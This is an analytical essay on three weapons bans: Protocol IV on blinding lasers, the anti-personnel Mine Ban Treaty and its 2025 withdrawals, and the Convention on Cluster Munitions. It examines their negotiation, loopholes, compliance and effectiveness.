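Doswald-Beck, a Red Cross lawyer who took part in the negotiations, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that when Sweden and Switzerland proposed outlawing the use of lasers against people in 1986, most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. The United States opposed a ban for longer than any other government. In 1988 its army lawyers concluded that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser would not cause unnecessary suffering. In January 1995 the American delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

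American policy then changed within weeks, according to Peters's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996). On 31 August 1995 the military awarded a $16.8 million contract for 50 LCMS weapons and 25 training units. The next day Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and backed negotiations for a ban. On 5 October the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS, and on 13 October the conference in Vienna adopted Protocol IV.

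Outside pressure contributed to the change. Human Rights Watch had published details of the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to Perry in July. Doswald-Beck adds that many governments stopped being indifferent when the LCMS and the ZM-87 appeared, because it was then clear that the weapons were close to sale and would spread. Experts convened by the Red Cross had warned in 1991 that rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most.

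Perry found that the weapon also had little support among senior officers, and a deputy undersecretary, Jan Lodal, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements". People inside the programmes explained to Human Rights Watch that a gunner could not easily tell whether the beam had hit, and that the laser added little on a battlefield full of guided weapons. But Lodal overstated the case, since the Marine Corps had a formal requirement for such a laser and ranked it fourteenth among 29 items it needed for close combat.

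### The protocol, article by article

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), or Protocol IV, forbids using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, or transferring them to anyone. The delegations disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The Americans thought it covered weapons for which blinding was only one function, the French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". At the Red Cross's urging, the conference wrote the American meaning into the text, so a weapon with several purposes is illegal if one of them is to blind.

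The article protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. The American delegation wanted this limit so that armies could still use lasers against optical systems. As a result, a laser designed to blind people only through binoculars or a gunsight seems to fall outside Article 1.

Article 2 covers lasers with other purposes. An early draft would have forbidden soldiers to use any laser beam to blind people permanently as a method of warfare. The United States and Britain feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident with a rangefinder, a laser that measures the distance to a target, would face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the victims deserved more concern than the potential defendants. The compromise placed the duty on states, which must take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training.

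Doswald-Beck infers from Article 2 that commanders may not order troops to blind people with any laser. That is a reasonable reading, but the rule is not explicit in the text. Delegates also suggested replacing ordinary rangefinders with eye-safe ones, a precaution that accidents made worthwhile. Human Rights Watch describes a 19-year-old German civilian who was watching an American tank on manoeuvres from about 25 metres away when he saw a red flash and lost part of the sight in both eyes.

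Article 3 exempts blindness that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that the exemption covers a beam that strikes a bystander or disables a camera, but not one aimed at a person holding binoculars, because the blindness would then be direct. Peters, who attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, still considers the clause a significant loophole.

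Government lawyers tried to narrow the ban further less than three weeks after its adoption. In a US Army memorandum of 1 November 1995, they argued that the conference had banned blinding soldiers en masse but not blinding an individual soldier. Two members of Congress protested, and Perry rejected the interpretation in May 1996.

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of sight. It equates serious disability with vision worse than 20/200, measured with both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision sees at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. Professor Marshall, an eye specialist, told delegates that this scale measures blur and suits diseases such as cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Some delegations insisted on a number anyway, and one said its weapons designers needed one.

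Under this measure, a soldier who loses one eye completely but keeps good vision in the other would apparently not count as blind. The injury must also be uncorrectable, so better medicine could shrink the ban. An article in Just Security disputes the Red Cross's claim that nothing can restore sight lost to a laser, and warns that bans on named technologies can go out of date. Retinal implants have since given some patients with damaged central vision a limited ability to read. If such treatment became routine, a government could argue that a weapon no longer caused permanent blindness as the protocol defines it.

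The protocol lets a party build and store blinding lasers, provided that it neither uses them nor transfers them to anyone, and it has no inspectors. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four opposed this because it would need verification measures that the conference had no time to negotiate. The conference also ran out of time for an Austrian clause that would have required parties to consult one another about compliance. The delegates agreed that the protocol should cover civil wars but left this out of the text. An amendment to the parent convention added it only in 2001.

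### Dazzlers, drone defences and handheld lasers

The protocol did not slow the military use of lasers. Rangefinders and target designators, which mark a target for a guided bomb, are standard equipment. American forces in Iraq used laser dazzlers to stop drivers who approached checkpoints without slowing down.

A dazzler differs from a blinding laser mainly in distance and exposure time. Safety standards allow about 25 watts per square metre on the eye for a quarter of a second, roughly the time it takes to blink. By a rough calculation, a 1-watt visible beam that widens by one metre per kilometre exceeds this limit out to about 220 metres. The limit has a safety margin of about ten, and intensity falls with the square of distance, so a retinal burn becomes likely within about 70 metres. Through 7×50 binoculars, that distance could grow to nearly 500 metres.

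Some experts told Human Rights Watch in 1995 that nobody could build a laser that would only dazzle people without blinding them. Some newer models measure the distance to the target and cut the beam when a person is too close, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. These safeguards are evidence that armies now make some effort to avoid blinding people, though perhaps mainly to protect their own troops and civilians.

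High-energy lasers, by contrast, heat a drone or missile until it fails. Stone (2026) reports in *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* that American forces shot down three drones in Texas with a laser in August 2026. Funk and Toropin (2026) report in *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* that American forces had mistakenly used one that February on a drone belonging to the US border agency. Ceder (2026) reports in *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights* that the head of the US Navy has since ordered faster delivery of such weapons to sailors. Article 1 doesn't cover these lasers because blinding is not one of their functions, although a reflected beam could injure eyes a long way off.

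Civilians can also buy lasers strong enough to blind, and some point them at aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration recorded 13,304 laser strikes on aircraft in 2023, nearly four times the 2012 figure. *Air Force to issue protective eyewear as laser pointer incidents surge* (Cohen, 2023) describes one military response. The number has fallen since, with 4,470 strikes recorded in 2026 by mid-September, according to *FAA says laser strikes on aircraft fell for the third consecutive year* (Washenko, 2026). *Laser Targets 737 at 34,000 Feet Over Wisconsin* (Ryan, 2026) describes an apparent strike on an airliner more than ten kilometres up, where a handheld beam is a distraction but not a threat to sight.

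### Allegations against armed forces

Doswald-Beck wrote that the protocol was the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet used in battle. This may not be quite true, since an American military intelligence centre judged it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq War. But the centre relied on unspecified reports and laser purchases, and its case is weak without medical evidence.

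The Gulf War produced better evidence of injury, but not of intent to blind. An American soldier measuring the distance to an Iraqi bunker saw a red flash from it and lost the vision in his left eye. Doctors found damage consistent with a laser burn, but the flash could have come from an Iraqi rangefinder. They found similar burns in a second soldier, who had been exercising among friendly forces.

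The table lists the main incidents involving armed forces and other state vessels since 1995. Evidence counts as strong if the accused government has admitted using a laser or investigators have physical proof, and as moderate if the other side has made a specific official complaint.

| Date | Allegation | Reported harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1997 | Russian merchant ship lased a Canadian military helicopter near Seattle | Lasting eye problems in two crew members | Weak: a search found no laser, and a US jury rejected one victim's claim |
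| March 2003 | North Korea lased two US Army helicopters, possibly with a ZM-87 | None | Moderate |
| April 2018 | Lasers from China's base in Djibouti hit US aircrew | Minor eye injuries to two airmen | Moderate: China denied it |
| February 2020 and February 2022 | Chinese warships lased US and Australian patrol aircraft | None | Moderate: China disputed both accounts |
| February 2023 | Chinese coast guard lased a Philippine coast guard ship | Brief loss of sight on the bridge | Strong for the laser: China said it used a handheld speed detector and a green pointer |
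| July 2025 | Chinese warship lased a German aircraft over the Red Sea | None | Moderate: China denied it |
| November 2025 | Russian ship *Yantar* lased British patrol pilots | None | Moderate |

None of these incidents shows a state permanently blinding anyone with a weapon designed for the purpose. Most are consistent with dazzling, harassment or the use of an ordinary rangefinder. They also happened outside armed conflict, and Protocol IV does not formally apply there, so even a proven case of deliberate blinding might not have breached it.

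The North Korean case is the most troubling because it is the only one that may have involved a blinding weapon. China reportedly built about 22 ZM-87s before it stopped production in 2000. North Korea never joined the protocol, and it is unclear how or when it could have acquired a ZM-87. China joined in 1998, so a later transfer would have breached the protocol.

### A success, or a ban on something nobody needed

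Scharre and Lamberth write that the ban has worked "remarkably well to date". They credit its simplicity, along with its narrowness and the lawful substitute, because a clear line lets each state know what to expect of the others. The line is less clear than they suggest, given the trouble over binoculars and the meaning of "specifically", but no government openly defends blinding soldiers.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) proposes the protocol as a model for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. It argues that the stigma of the ban on blinding lasers may help explain why no state, including those outside the protocol, had produced or used them. "Produced" is too strong, since both China and the United States had working weapons in 1995. But the paper is right that the ban allowed the development of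 medical, industrial and other military lasers to continue.

Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, agrees that the ban succeeded but disputes that it is a good model for banning autonomous weapons. She argues that states knew exactly what they were giving up and lost little, because a dazzler can often achieve the same military result. Autonomous weapons, in her view, are uniquely useful in some situations, already in service in some forms and hard to define. She also notes that the ban has a strange moral result, since an army may use a laser to kill a soldier but not to blind one permanently.

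Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers would not have transformed war and that autonomous weapons might, and concludes that a ban on autonomous weapons is therefore more urgent. Crootof's reply is more convincing, because states are less willing to give up a weapon the more important it is, however strong the reasons for a ban.

Crootof's argument does not rule out that the protocol had an effect, and the strongest evidence of one is the cancellation of the LCMS. The Pentagon had classed the LCMS as an anti-optics weapon, and its lawyers had written in 1994 that a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not cover it. The Pentagon still cancelled it five weeks after signing the contract, saying it wanted to lead the Vienna negotiations by giving up such lasers. The United States therefore gave up more than the text required. But this was a small sacrifice if most senior officers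 did not want the weapon, and $16.8 million was a small sum for the Pentagon.

### What would count as a test

The best evidence that the ban restrained an army would be a record of a blinding laser project that legal advisers stopped because of Protocol IV. The record would also need to show that the general staff had asked for the weapon after 1995, that its engineers could supply one at an acceptable price, and that a dazzler would not do the job. Such records may exist, because states that belong to the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review the legality of new weapons, but few states publish them.

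If archives showed that armies in many countries, including those outside the protocol, had examined blinding lasers and found them useless, the ban would look mostly redundant. The history of the American programmes gives some support to this view, though the Marine Corps requirement counts against it.

Comparing members with non-members would also help. Iran and North Korea have no treaty obligation, and lasers are now cheap enough for either to use widely. If they fielded blinding weapons while similarly armed members did not, that would suggest membership matters. A single disputed incident in 2003 is too little evidence to draw a conclusion.

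Battlefield injuries are the most direct check on whether blinding lasers are being used. Permanent blinding on any scale would send soldiers to hospital with retinal burns and no other wounds. Doctors in a long war between well-equipped armies, such as the one in Ukraine, could notice this pattern, and if they looked for it and didn't find it, that would suggest the lasers were not in wide use. Even then, researchers would need to know whether commanders had considered the weapon and rejected it, since an army that prefers to kill an exposed soldier with a drone has no use for a laser that blinds.

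## Anti-personnel mines

The Mine Ban Treaty is a better test than the laser protocol of whether a ban can restrain armies, because armies clearly wanted anti-personnel mines. More than 50 countries had made the mines by the mid-1990s. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had produced only modest limits, because every participating state had to agree, including the heaviest users. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, got around this requirement. At the end of a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, he invited governments to return in fourteen months and sign a finished treaty. In December 1997, 122 countries did so, and the treaty entered into force in March 1999.

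### What the treaty forbids and allows

The ban on using, making, holding and transferring the mines applies in all circumstances, including war, and members may not attach reservations. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, although the other members can extend the clearance deadline.

The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine by what sets it off. It therefore covers mines that explode when a person comes near and home-made bombs that a victim triggers, as the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) explains.

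Mines that a vehicle sets off remain lawful, even if they have a device that explodes when someone tries to lift them. Members disagree about devices so sensitive that a passer-by could trigger one by accident. Mines that a soldier fires on command are also lawful, so a Claymore mine, which sprays steel balls in one direction, is legal if a soldier triggers it with a switch but illegal if it has a tripwire. An inspector who found Claymores in a warehouse could not tell from the mines alone how the army meant to trigger them.

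Members may also keep a small number of mines for training. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that 62 did so and that Finland and Bangladesh each kept more than 12,000.

### Results since 1999

The ban's clearest result is the destruction of stockpiles. According to Landmine Monitor, 94 treaty members have finished destroying theirs, a total of more than 55 million mines. Deminers working in members' territory destroyed at least 105,640 anti-personnel mines in 2024, and at that rate clearing 55 million would take about 520 years. Many of the stockpiled mines would never have left their warehouses, but destroying a mine there is far easier than finding it in a field.

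Production and trade also shrank. Landmine Monitor lists 12 producers, all outside the treaty, but identifies only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea as likely to be making or developing mines now. The only recent transfers it reports are the two American shipments to Ukraine in late 2024, though Iran has advertised mines for export.

Clearance has gone more slowly. The number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024, and 32 members have cleared every minefield they know of. Croatia finished in March 2026 after nearly 30 years of work. In 2014 members set a goal of finishing by 2025, but only five completed clearance in those years. Of the 32 members that still had clearance deadlines in 2025, 26 had been at work for 20 years or more.

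The area figures need careful reading because most land returns to use without any digging. Members released 1,115 square kilometres in 2024, about 80% of it through non-technical survey, in which teams interview residents and check records until they are satisfied that an area holds no mines. For 2025, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) cites a Landmine Monitor estimate that 22 members cleared 388 square kilometres, 18% less than the year before. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) gives 163 square kilometres. The two must define clearance differently, but both report a decline.

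The table shows the number of people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war, using the totals Landmine Monitor first published for each year.

| Year | Recorded casualties |
|---|---|
| 1999 | About 9,000 |
| 2013 | About 3,300 |
| 2016 | About 8,600 |
| 2020 | 7,073 |
| 2021 | 5,544 |
| 2022 | 4,710 |
| 2023 | 5,757 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

Casualties fell by almost two-thirds between 1999 and 2013, then rose sharply with the wars in Syria, Afghanistan, Yemen and elsewhere. In 2024 factory-made anti-personnel mines killed or injured 1,540 people, about a quarter of the total. That was three times the 2020 figure and the most since 2011. Improvised mines harmed 2,077, more than any other type. Armed groups used anti-personnel mines in ten member states during the period that Landmine Monitor's 2025 edition covers. The treaty binds governments, but groups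 that never joined it can make their own mines because the cost of starting is low.

Half of the civilian casualties of known age in 2025 were children. The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the high total largely to Myanmar, which had the most casualties of any country. But Myanmar's casualties fell from 2,029 in 2024 to 1,891 in 2025, while Syria's rose from 1,015 to 1,602, an increase equal to about 90% of the worldwide rise. Many Syrians returned to homes in mined areas after the Assad government fell. So the five European withdrawals can have contributed almost nothing to the 2025 total, although Human Rights Watch links it partly to new production and acquisition.

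### Reports in place of inspections

Each member sends the UN Secretary-General an annual report on its remaining stocks, the mines it keeps for training, and its progress with clearance. No inspectors check these reports. The treaty lets members send a fact-finding mission to a country they suspect of a breach, but they sent none in the treaty's first 25 years.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines set up Landmine Monitor in June 1998. Landmine Monitor describes itself as the treaty's de facto monitoring regime, but not as a formal inspection system. Its researchers compare official reports with news, social media, field visits and information from local campaigners, but it does not send them into war zones. Several member governments help pay for it, and campaigners who want the ban to succeed run it, so it has an interest in the result.

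Landmine Monitor does criticise members of the treaty. It reports that Greece and Ukraine are in violation because they still hold stocks they should have destroyed by 2008 and 2010 respectively. It also cites Ukrainian social media posts suggesting that companies and individuals in Ukraine are making anti-personnel mines. Its casualty counts can change a great deal as evidence arrives. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026), published in June, gave 745 casualties for Myanmar in 2025, well under half the final figure.

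This system is better at detecting use than hidden stocks. Mines in the ground injure people and leave fragments, but a government may have mines in its warehouses that no outsider knows about. Even when a mine explodes, it can be hard to prove who laid it. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying mines along their disputed border, and Cambodia denied it. Mines from Cambodia's civil war still lie in the area, so an investigator would have to show that the ones that injured Thai soldiers were newly laid.

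### The five withdrawals

Until 2025 no state had ever left the treaty. Then five did so within two months of one another.

| State | Gave notice | Left | Plans for the mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Part of the Baltic Defence Line |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Part of the Baltic Defence Line |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Tens of thousands |
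| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million, with production from 2028 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Nearly 15 million, from Polish manufacturers |

The governments gave much the same reason. In March 2025 the Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence said the threat had changed fundamentally since Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003. Russia had never joined the treaty and was using its vast stocks of mines against Ukraine, a member. The ministry also called mines an "effective and relatively low-price means" of stopping infantry, so price was part of the argument. Ministers wanted the decision to show Russia that their countries would use every necessary measure to defend themselves. All five governments promised to keep obeying the other laws of war.

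A departing state must explain its reasons in full to the other members and to the UN Security Council. The six months' notice and the bar on leaving during a war gave the five a motive to act early. Lithuania's notice ran out on 27 December 2025. If Russia had invaded the day before, Lithuania would have been barred from using anti-personnel mines until the war ended. *Legality and Reality*, a June 2026 brief from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, argues that the five left while they still lawfully could.

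Poland's plan is by far the largest. Its 15 million mines would equal more than a quarter of all the mines that 94 members destroyed. That is roughly 24 mines for every metre of Poland's land border with Russia and Belarus, which is about 630 kilometres long. Finland's million would come to less than one per metre of its 1,340-kilometre border with Russia. Neither army would spread its mines evenly along the border, and Poland presumably wants large reserves.

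Geekweek's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* reports that the Polish army was consulting manufacturers by July 2026, and that Belma, a company in Bydgoszcz, hoped to make millions of mines. Spider's Web's *Tym Polska chce zatrzymać wrogich żołnierzy* (2026) describes new Polish designs, including tripwire mines and mines that jump into the air before scattering fragments.

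Budgets for anti-personnel mines are harder to establish. Lithuania promised hundreds of millions of euros for mines, but that total also covers anti-tank mines, which the treaty never banned. At 1990s prices, adjusted for inflation, Poland's order would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

Some of the new mines may be for export. LRT cites a Reuters report from July 2025 that Lithuania and Finland wanted to supply Ukraine as well as themselves. The treaty no longer bars them from selling mines once they have left it, but it still prohibits Ukraine from acquiring them.

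### Ukraine's claimed suspension

Ukraine could not leave the mine treaty during the war. The treaty has no clause on suspension, so Ukraine based its July 2025 suspension on the general law of treaties. Its foreign ministry argued that the present circumstances did not exist when Ukraine signed and ratified the treaty, and that nobody could have foreseen them.

This argument relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main agreement on how treaties work. A state may leave or suspend a treaty if an unforeseen change in circumstances radically transforms what the treaty requires of it, and if the original circumstances were an essential reason for joining. The International Court of Justice has treated this rule as customary law.

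The weakness in Ukraine's case is that the mine treaty exists to restrain armies at war. War makes the duty not to lay mines much harder to bear, but does not change it. If a large invasion were enough to suspend the treaty, its bar on leaving during a war would mean very little. Ukraine's strongest point is that in 2005 few governments expected Russia to try to conquer it. But an unexpected invasion does not make the treaty's wartime requirements unexpected, and ICDS also finds the argument difficult to sustain.

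The other members rejected the suspension at a meeting that Ukraine did not attend. They called on Ukraine to "further engage within the framework of the Convention" but imposed no penalty. ICDS suggests that another member could try to bring a legal case, but it would first have to show that each member owes its duties to all the others, which would let a state sue without having been harmed itself.

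Ukraine has openly breached the ban while still a member. It accepted anti-personnel mines from the United States despite having promised never to acquire them, and Landmine Monitor reports growing indications that it used such mines in 2024 and 2025, though the scale is unclear. The ban has eroded further in Ukraine than in the five states that left lawfully, none of which is known to have laid a mine.

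Clearing Ukraine of mines after the war could take decades. By February 2026, mines and other explosives may have contaminated about 132,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country. Even if surveys found 95% of that land to be safe, clearing the remaining 6,600 square kilometres would take all the world's clearance teams about 40 years at their 2025 rate of 163 square kilometres a year.

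### Norway stays

Eight members of the treaty bordered Russia at the start of 2025. Five have left, and Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty. The other two are Norway and Belarus, a Russian ally.

Norway, like Finland, borders Russia and belongs to NATO. It could buy mines as cheaply as Poland and is richer than any of the states that left, but it has stayed in the treaty. In 2025 it chaired a working group on a fund to help members clear mines from their land. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that weakening the commitment would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines again.

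Mines cost about the same for all eight countries, and all faced the same lack of inspectors, so neither factor can explain why some left and others stayed. Neither changed much in the years before 2025, while the perceived threat from Russia did. A low price may still have been necessary for leaving, because Poland probably would not plan to buy 15 million mines if they were expensive.

Several things other than principle distinguish Norway from the states that left the treaty. Its border with Russia is only 198 kilometres long and runs through thinly populated Arctic land far from Oslo. Governments negotiated the treaty's final text in Oslo in 1997, and Norwegian People's Aid is one of the world's largest demining organisations, so the ban has strong domestic support. The Soviet Union invaded Finland in 1939 and annexed the Baltic states in 1940, whereas the Soviet troops who entered northern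 Norway in 1944 to fight the Germans left the following year. With only one country in the comparison, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most.

Alliance membership does not explain the difference either. Finland joined the mine treaty in 2012, when it had no allies bound to defend it, and left after entering NATO in 2023. Danger alone does not always drive states away, since Lebanon joined in 2026 during an armed conflict. Global Issues reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, commended Lebanon for joining and urged the five states that had left to return. Lebanon's position is different, though, because its territory already contains many mines and membership entitles it to seek help with clearing them.

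### Whether the mines are worth having

The military case for anti-personnel mines rests mostly on the war in Ukraine. In the summer and autumn of 2022, Ukrainian forces retook more than 6,000 square kilometres in the Kharkiv and Kherson regions. Russia then built the Surovikin Line, which combined trenches, obstacles and dense minefields over more than 800 kilometres, and the Ukrainian offensive against it stalled in 2023. ICDS says the line played a significant role in this, and that mines channel attackers into places where artillery and drones can hit them. Mines also slow down even attackers with clearance equipment, and fear of mines wears down their morale.

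ICDS says that its tactical discussion covers landmines in general, including anti-vehicle mines. This is a serious limitation because the five states could always lay anti-vehicle mines. Artillery and aircraft also supported the Surovikin Line, so its success does not show how much anti-personnel mines added.

Anti-personnel mines seem to add to the protection that anti-vehicle mines give. Soldiers on foot can lift anti-vehicle mines by hand, but this is slow and dangerous when anti-personnel mines are laid among them. Later in the war, Russia increasingly attacked with small groups of infantry, who can walk across a field of anti-vehicle mines without setting them off. Both armies have kept laying anti-personnel mines, which they would be unlikely to do if the mines were useless.

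Critics of the withdrawals include Raymond Johansen, head of Norwegian People's Aid, who argues that anti-personnel mines have very little use in modern warfare and harm almost only civilians. Rachel Stohl, of the Stimson Center in Washington, wrote in March 2025 that leaving the treaty was highly unlikely to give the departing states a significant military advantage. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns of more civilian casualties and weaker humanitarian protections.

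The critics' best-known statistic is that civilians made up 84% of casualties in 2025. This is strong evidence of harm but doesn't measure military value well. The total includes people injured by decades-old mines and other munitions, and armies at war tend to keep their losses secret. Landmine Monitor recorded only 293 casualties in Ukraine in 2024, which almost certainly leaves out most of the soldiers killed or injured by mines there. A minefield can also succeed without hurting anyone, if the enemy goes around it.

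The new mines may be less dangerous to civilians than the old ones because, according to ICDS, manufacturers can make them destroy themselves after a set time. Some fail to do so, though, and if Poland laid a million mines with a 1% failure rate, 10,000 would remain. The Baltic states plan to lay theirs only if fighting breaks out, which would keep civilians safe in peacetime but leave soldiers little time to lay and record the minefields properly.

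Anti-personnel mines are probably useful to a defender with a long front and few soldiers. But neither side of the debate has good evidence on how much they add to the anti-vehicle mines, artillery and drones that the five states could have used without leaving the treaty.

### American policy and members elsewhere

The United States never joined the treaty, but for three decades it behaved much like a member. Abramson notes that it made no new mines, used them in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid more than any other country for demining. The defence secretary's memo of December 2025 removes geographic limits and lets senior regional commanders decide where to use "non-persistent" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves. The treaty bans these too, because a person can still set them off. The memo ordered a new policy but did not set out all the details. It is unclear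 whether the Trump administration has continued to send mines to Ukraine.

Stohl suspects that the American shipments of late 2024 helped cause the European withdrawals by weakening the norm against mines. The timing fits, since four defence ministers recommended leaving the treaty four months after Washington announced the first shipment. But the ministers cited Russia, not the American example, and their fear of Russia is enough to explain the decision.

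No member outside Russia's neighbourhood had left by December 2026. The final report of the December 2025 meeting expressed "regret" over the withdrawals and called them a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this criticism was too weak, while some other delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns. This response, softer than condemnation, may make a future exit easier to justify.

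Smaller signs of trouble include the allegations against Cambodia and a pause in 2025 in Greece's shipments of old mines to Croatia for destruction. Greece started the shipments only in 2024, 16 years after its deadline. A pause can have an ordinary administrative cause, so it is weak evidence that Greece wants to keep the mines.

Canada still calls the treaty a core priority, but it leads the NATO force in Latvia, whose defence plans now include anti-personnel mines. In October 2025 it told the United Nations that it regretted the withdrawals but blamed them on Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The treaty forbids members to help anyone lay mines. When Canada ratified it in 1997, it declared that taking part in operations with a non-member that used mines would not by itself count as assistance. Under that reading, Canadian soldiers could fight alongside Latvian troops who were laying mines but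 could not help them do it.

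## Cluster munitions

An army that fires cluster munitions can create a minefield by accident. The weapon scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, and one attack can release thousands of them. The United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a legal introduction to the treaty, uses the example of an airstrip to explain the weapon's appeal. One large bomb makes a single crater, whereas submunitions can damage the whole runway.

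### Failed submunitions

Each submunition has its own fuse, and some fail, particularly on soft ground or in trees. A common American artillery shell holds 88 submunitions. If an army fires 100 of these shells and 5% of the submunitions fail, 440 live duds remain. At the same failure rate, 100 ordinary shells would leave five duds.

Laos is still clearing submunitions dropped between 1964 and 1973. According to Xinhua's *Laos calls for shared humanitarian responsibility to heal wounds of war* (2026), about 270 million fell on the country and roughly 30% did not explode, leaving some 80 million. The national clearance agency has disposed of 2.08 million explosive items of all kinds since 1996. At that pace, clearing 80 million would take more than 1,100 years.

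### What the definition leaves out

The 2008 treaty, as reproduced by the Parliament of Australia, defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. The definition excludes munitions that release flares or smoke, those made only for air defence, and those meant to produce electrical or electronic effects.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions also excludes a small class of precise weapons. These must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each heavier than four kilograms and designed to find and attack a single target. Each submunition must also have an electronic self-destruct mechanism and an electronic way to deactivate itself if that fails. Germany can therefore be a party and keep its SMArt 155 shell, which carries two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles.

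A weapon needs all of these features to be exempt, so a better fuse alone is not enough. The Israeli M85 submunition had a self-destruct device, and its makers advertised a very low failure rate. After Israel used it in Lebanon in 2006, deminers found that about one in ten had failed to explode. A treaty that permitted any munition with a low enough failure rate would have depended on manufacturers' tests.

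The convention does not apply to mines, according to the United Nations text, so a shell that scatters anti-vehicle mines is lawful under both this treaty and the Mine Ban Treaty. Mine Action Review's *Clearing CMR 2026 Ukraine* (2026) reports a newer difficulty, that drones in Ukraine increasingly drop submunitions. Taking a bomblet out of its shell probably doesn't make it lawful, because the convention's definition of a cluster munition includes the submunitions. But a grenade made for a drone to drop singly is not a submunition and remains lawful.

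### Members and non-members

Only ten countries used cluster munitions in the convention's first 15 years, and none was a party to it, according to UN News (2025). The five confirmed users in the year to mid-2026 were not parties either. Iran fired them repeatedly at Israel in 2026, Thailand used them against Cambodia in their 2025 border conflict, and Myanmar, Russia and Ukraine continued to use them. Researchers could not verify allegations that Israel, Pakistan, the United States and Yemen's Houthi forces also used them.

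The scale of Thailand's use is uncertain. The head of Cambodia's demining agency estimated that Thailand used 6 to 7 million submunitions, affecting 349 villages (Agence Kampuchea Presse, *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use*, 2026). At 88 submunitions per shell, that would be roughly 70,000 to 80,000 shells in a few weeks of heavy fighting. The estimate looks high, and it comes from one side of the conflict.

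The main doubt about the convention is that a treaty can keep every member and still not reduce the use of a weapon if the main users never joined. But forty-two members did destroy all their declared stocks, which held 179 million submunitions, about two-thirds as many as fell on Laos. Britain fired cluster shells around Basra in 2003, joined the convention in 2010, and has since bombed Libya and Islamic State without cluster munitions. By then it also had plenty of guided bombs, so it gave up less than it would have a generation earlier.

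Mali may be the first party to the convention to break its ban on use. Mine Action Review, which tracks clearance, describes two air strikes on armed groups in northern Mali in mid-May 2026. The Malian army claimed responsibility for both but did not name the munitions. Photographs and video from the second site show unexploded submunitions and part of a Russian-made RBK-500 bomb, a type that holds 565 submunitions. Mali says no independent evidence supports the allegation, and no humanitarian organisation can reach the area.

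The case against Mali is fairly strong, because the place and time match a strike its army announced, and the rebels have no known aircraft that could drop a cluster bomb. Russia's Africa Corps, which fights alongside the army, may have supplied or dropped the bomb. Mine Action Review argues that Mali would be in breach either way, because a state is responsible for the foreign forces it contracts. Still, a rebel group collected some of the remnants, and only an independent visit could settle the question.

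### American shells for Ukraine

In July 2023 the United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions from its ageing stocks. Ordinary artillery shells were running short, and the Biden administration presented the cluster shells as a stopgap until factories could make more ordinary ones. American law barred the export of cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1%, so President Biden waived the rule. The United States had paid for the shells decades earlier and would have had to pay to dismantle them, so price was hardly an obstacle. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) counts at least seven transfers by October 2024.

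Some of the shells crossed Germany on the way. Article 1 of the treaty (UK Government copy) forbids members to transfer cluster munitions or to assist anyone in doing something the treaty prohibits. But the treaty's definition of a transfer requires a change of ownership and control as well as physical movement. Germany never owned the shells, so it did not transfer them. It is less clear whether Germany assisted the United States by letting them through.

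Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy* lists transit among the questions of interpretation that treaty members have not settled. Article 21 adds to the difficulty because it lets members cooperate militarily with states outside the treaty that may use cluster munitions, while requiring members to discourage that use. Interpreting the treaty to prohibit transit seems closer to its purpose, since a ban that lets the weapons pass safely to a battlefield does little for the people living there. But a member that hosts American bases would find that prohibition hard to enforce.

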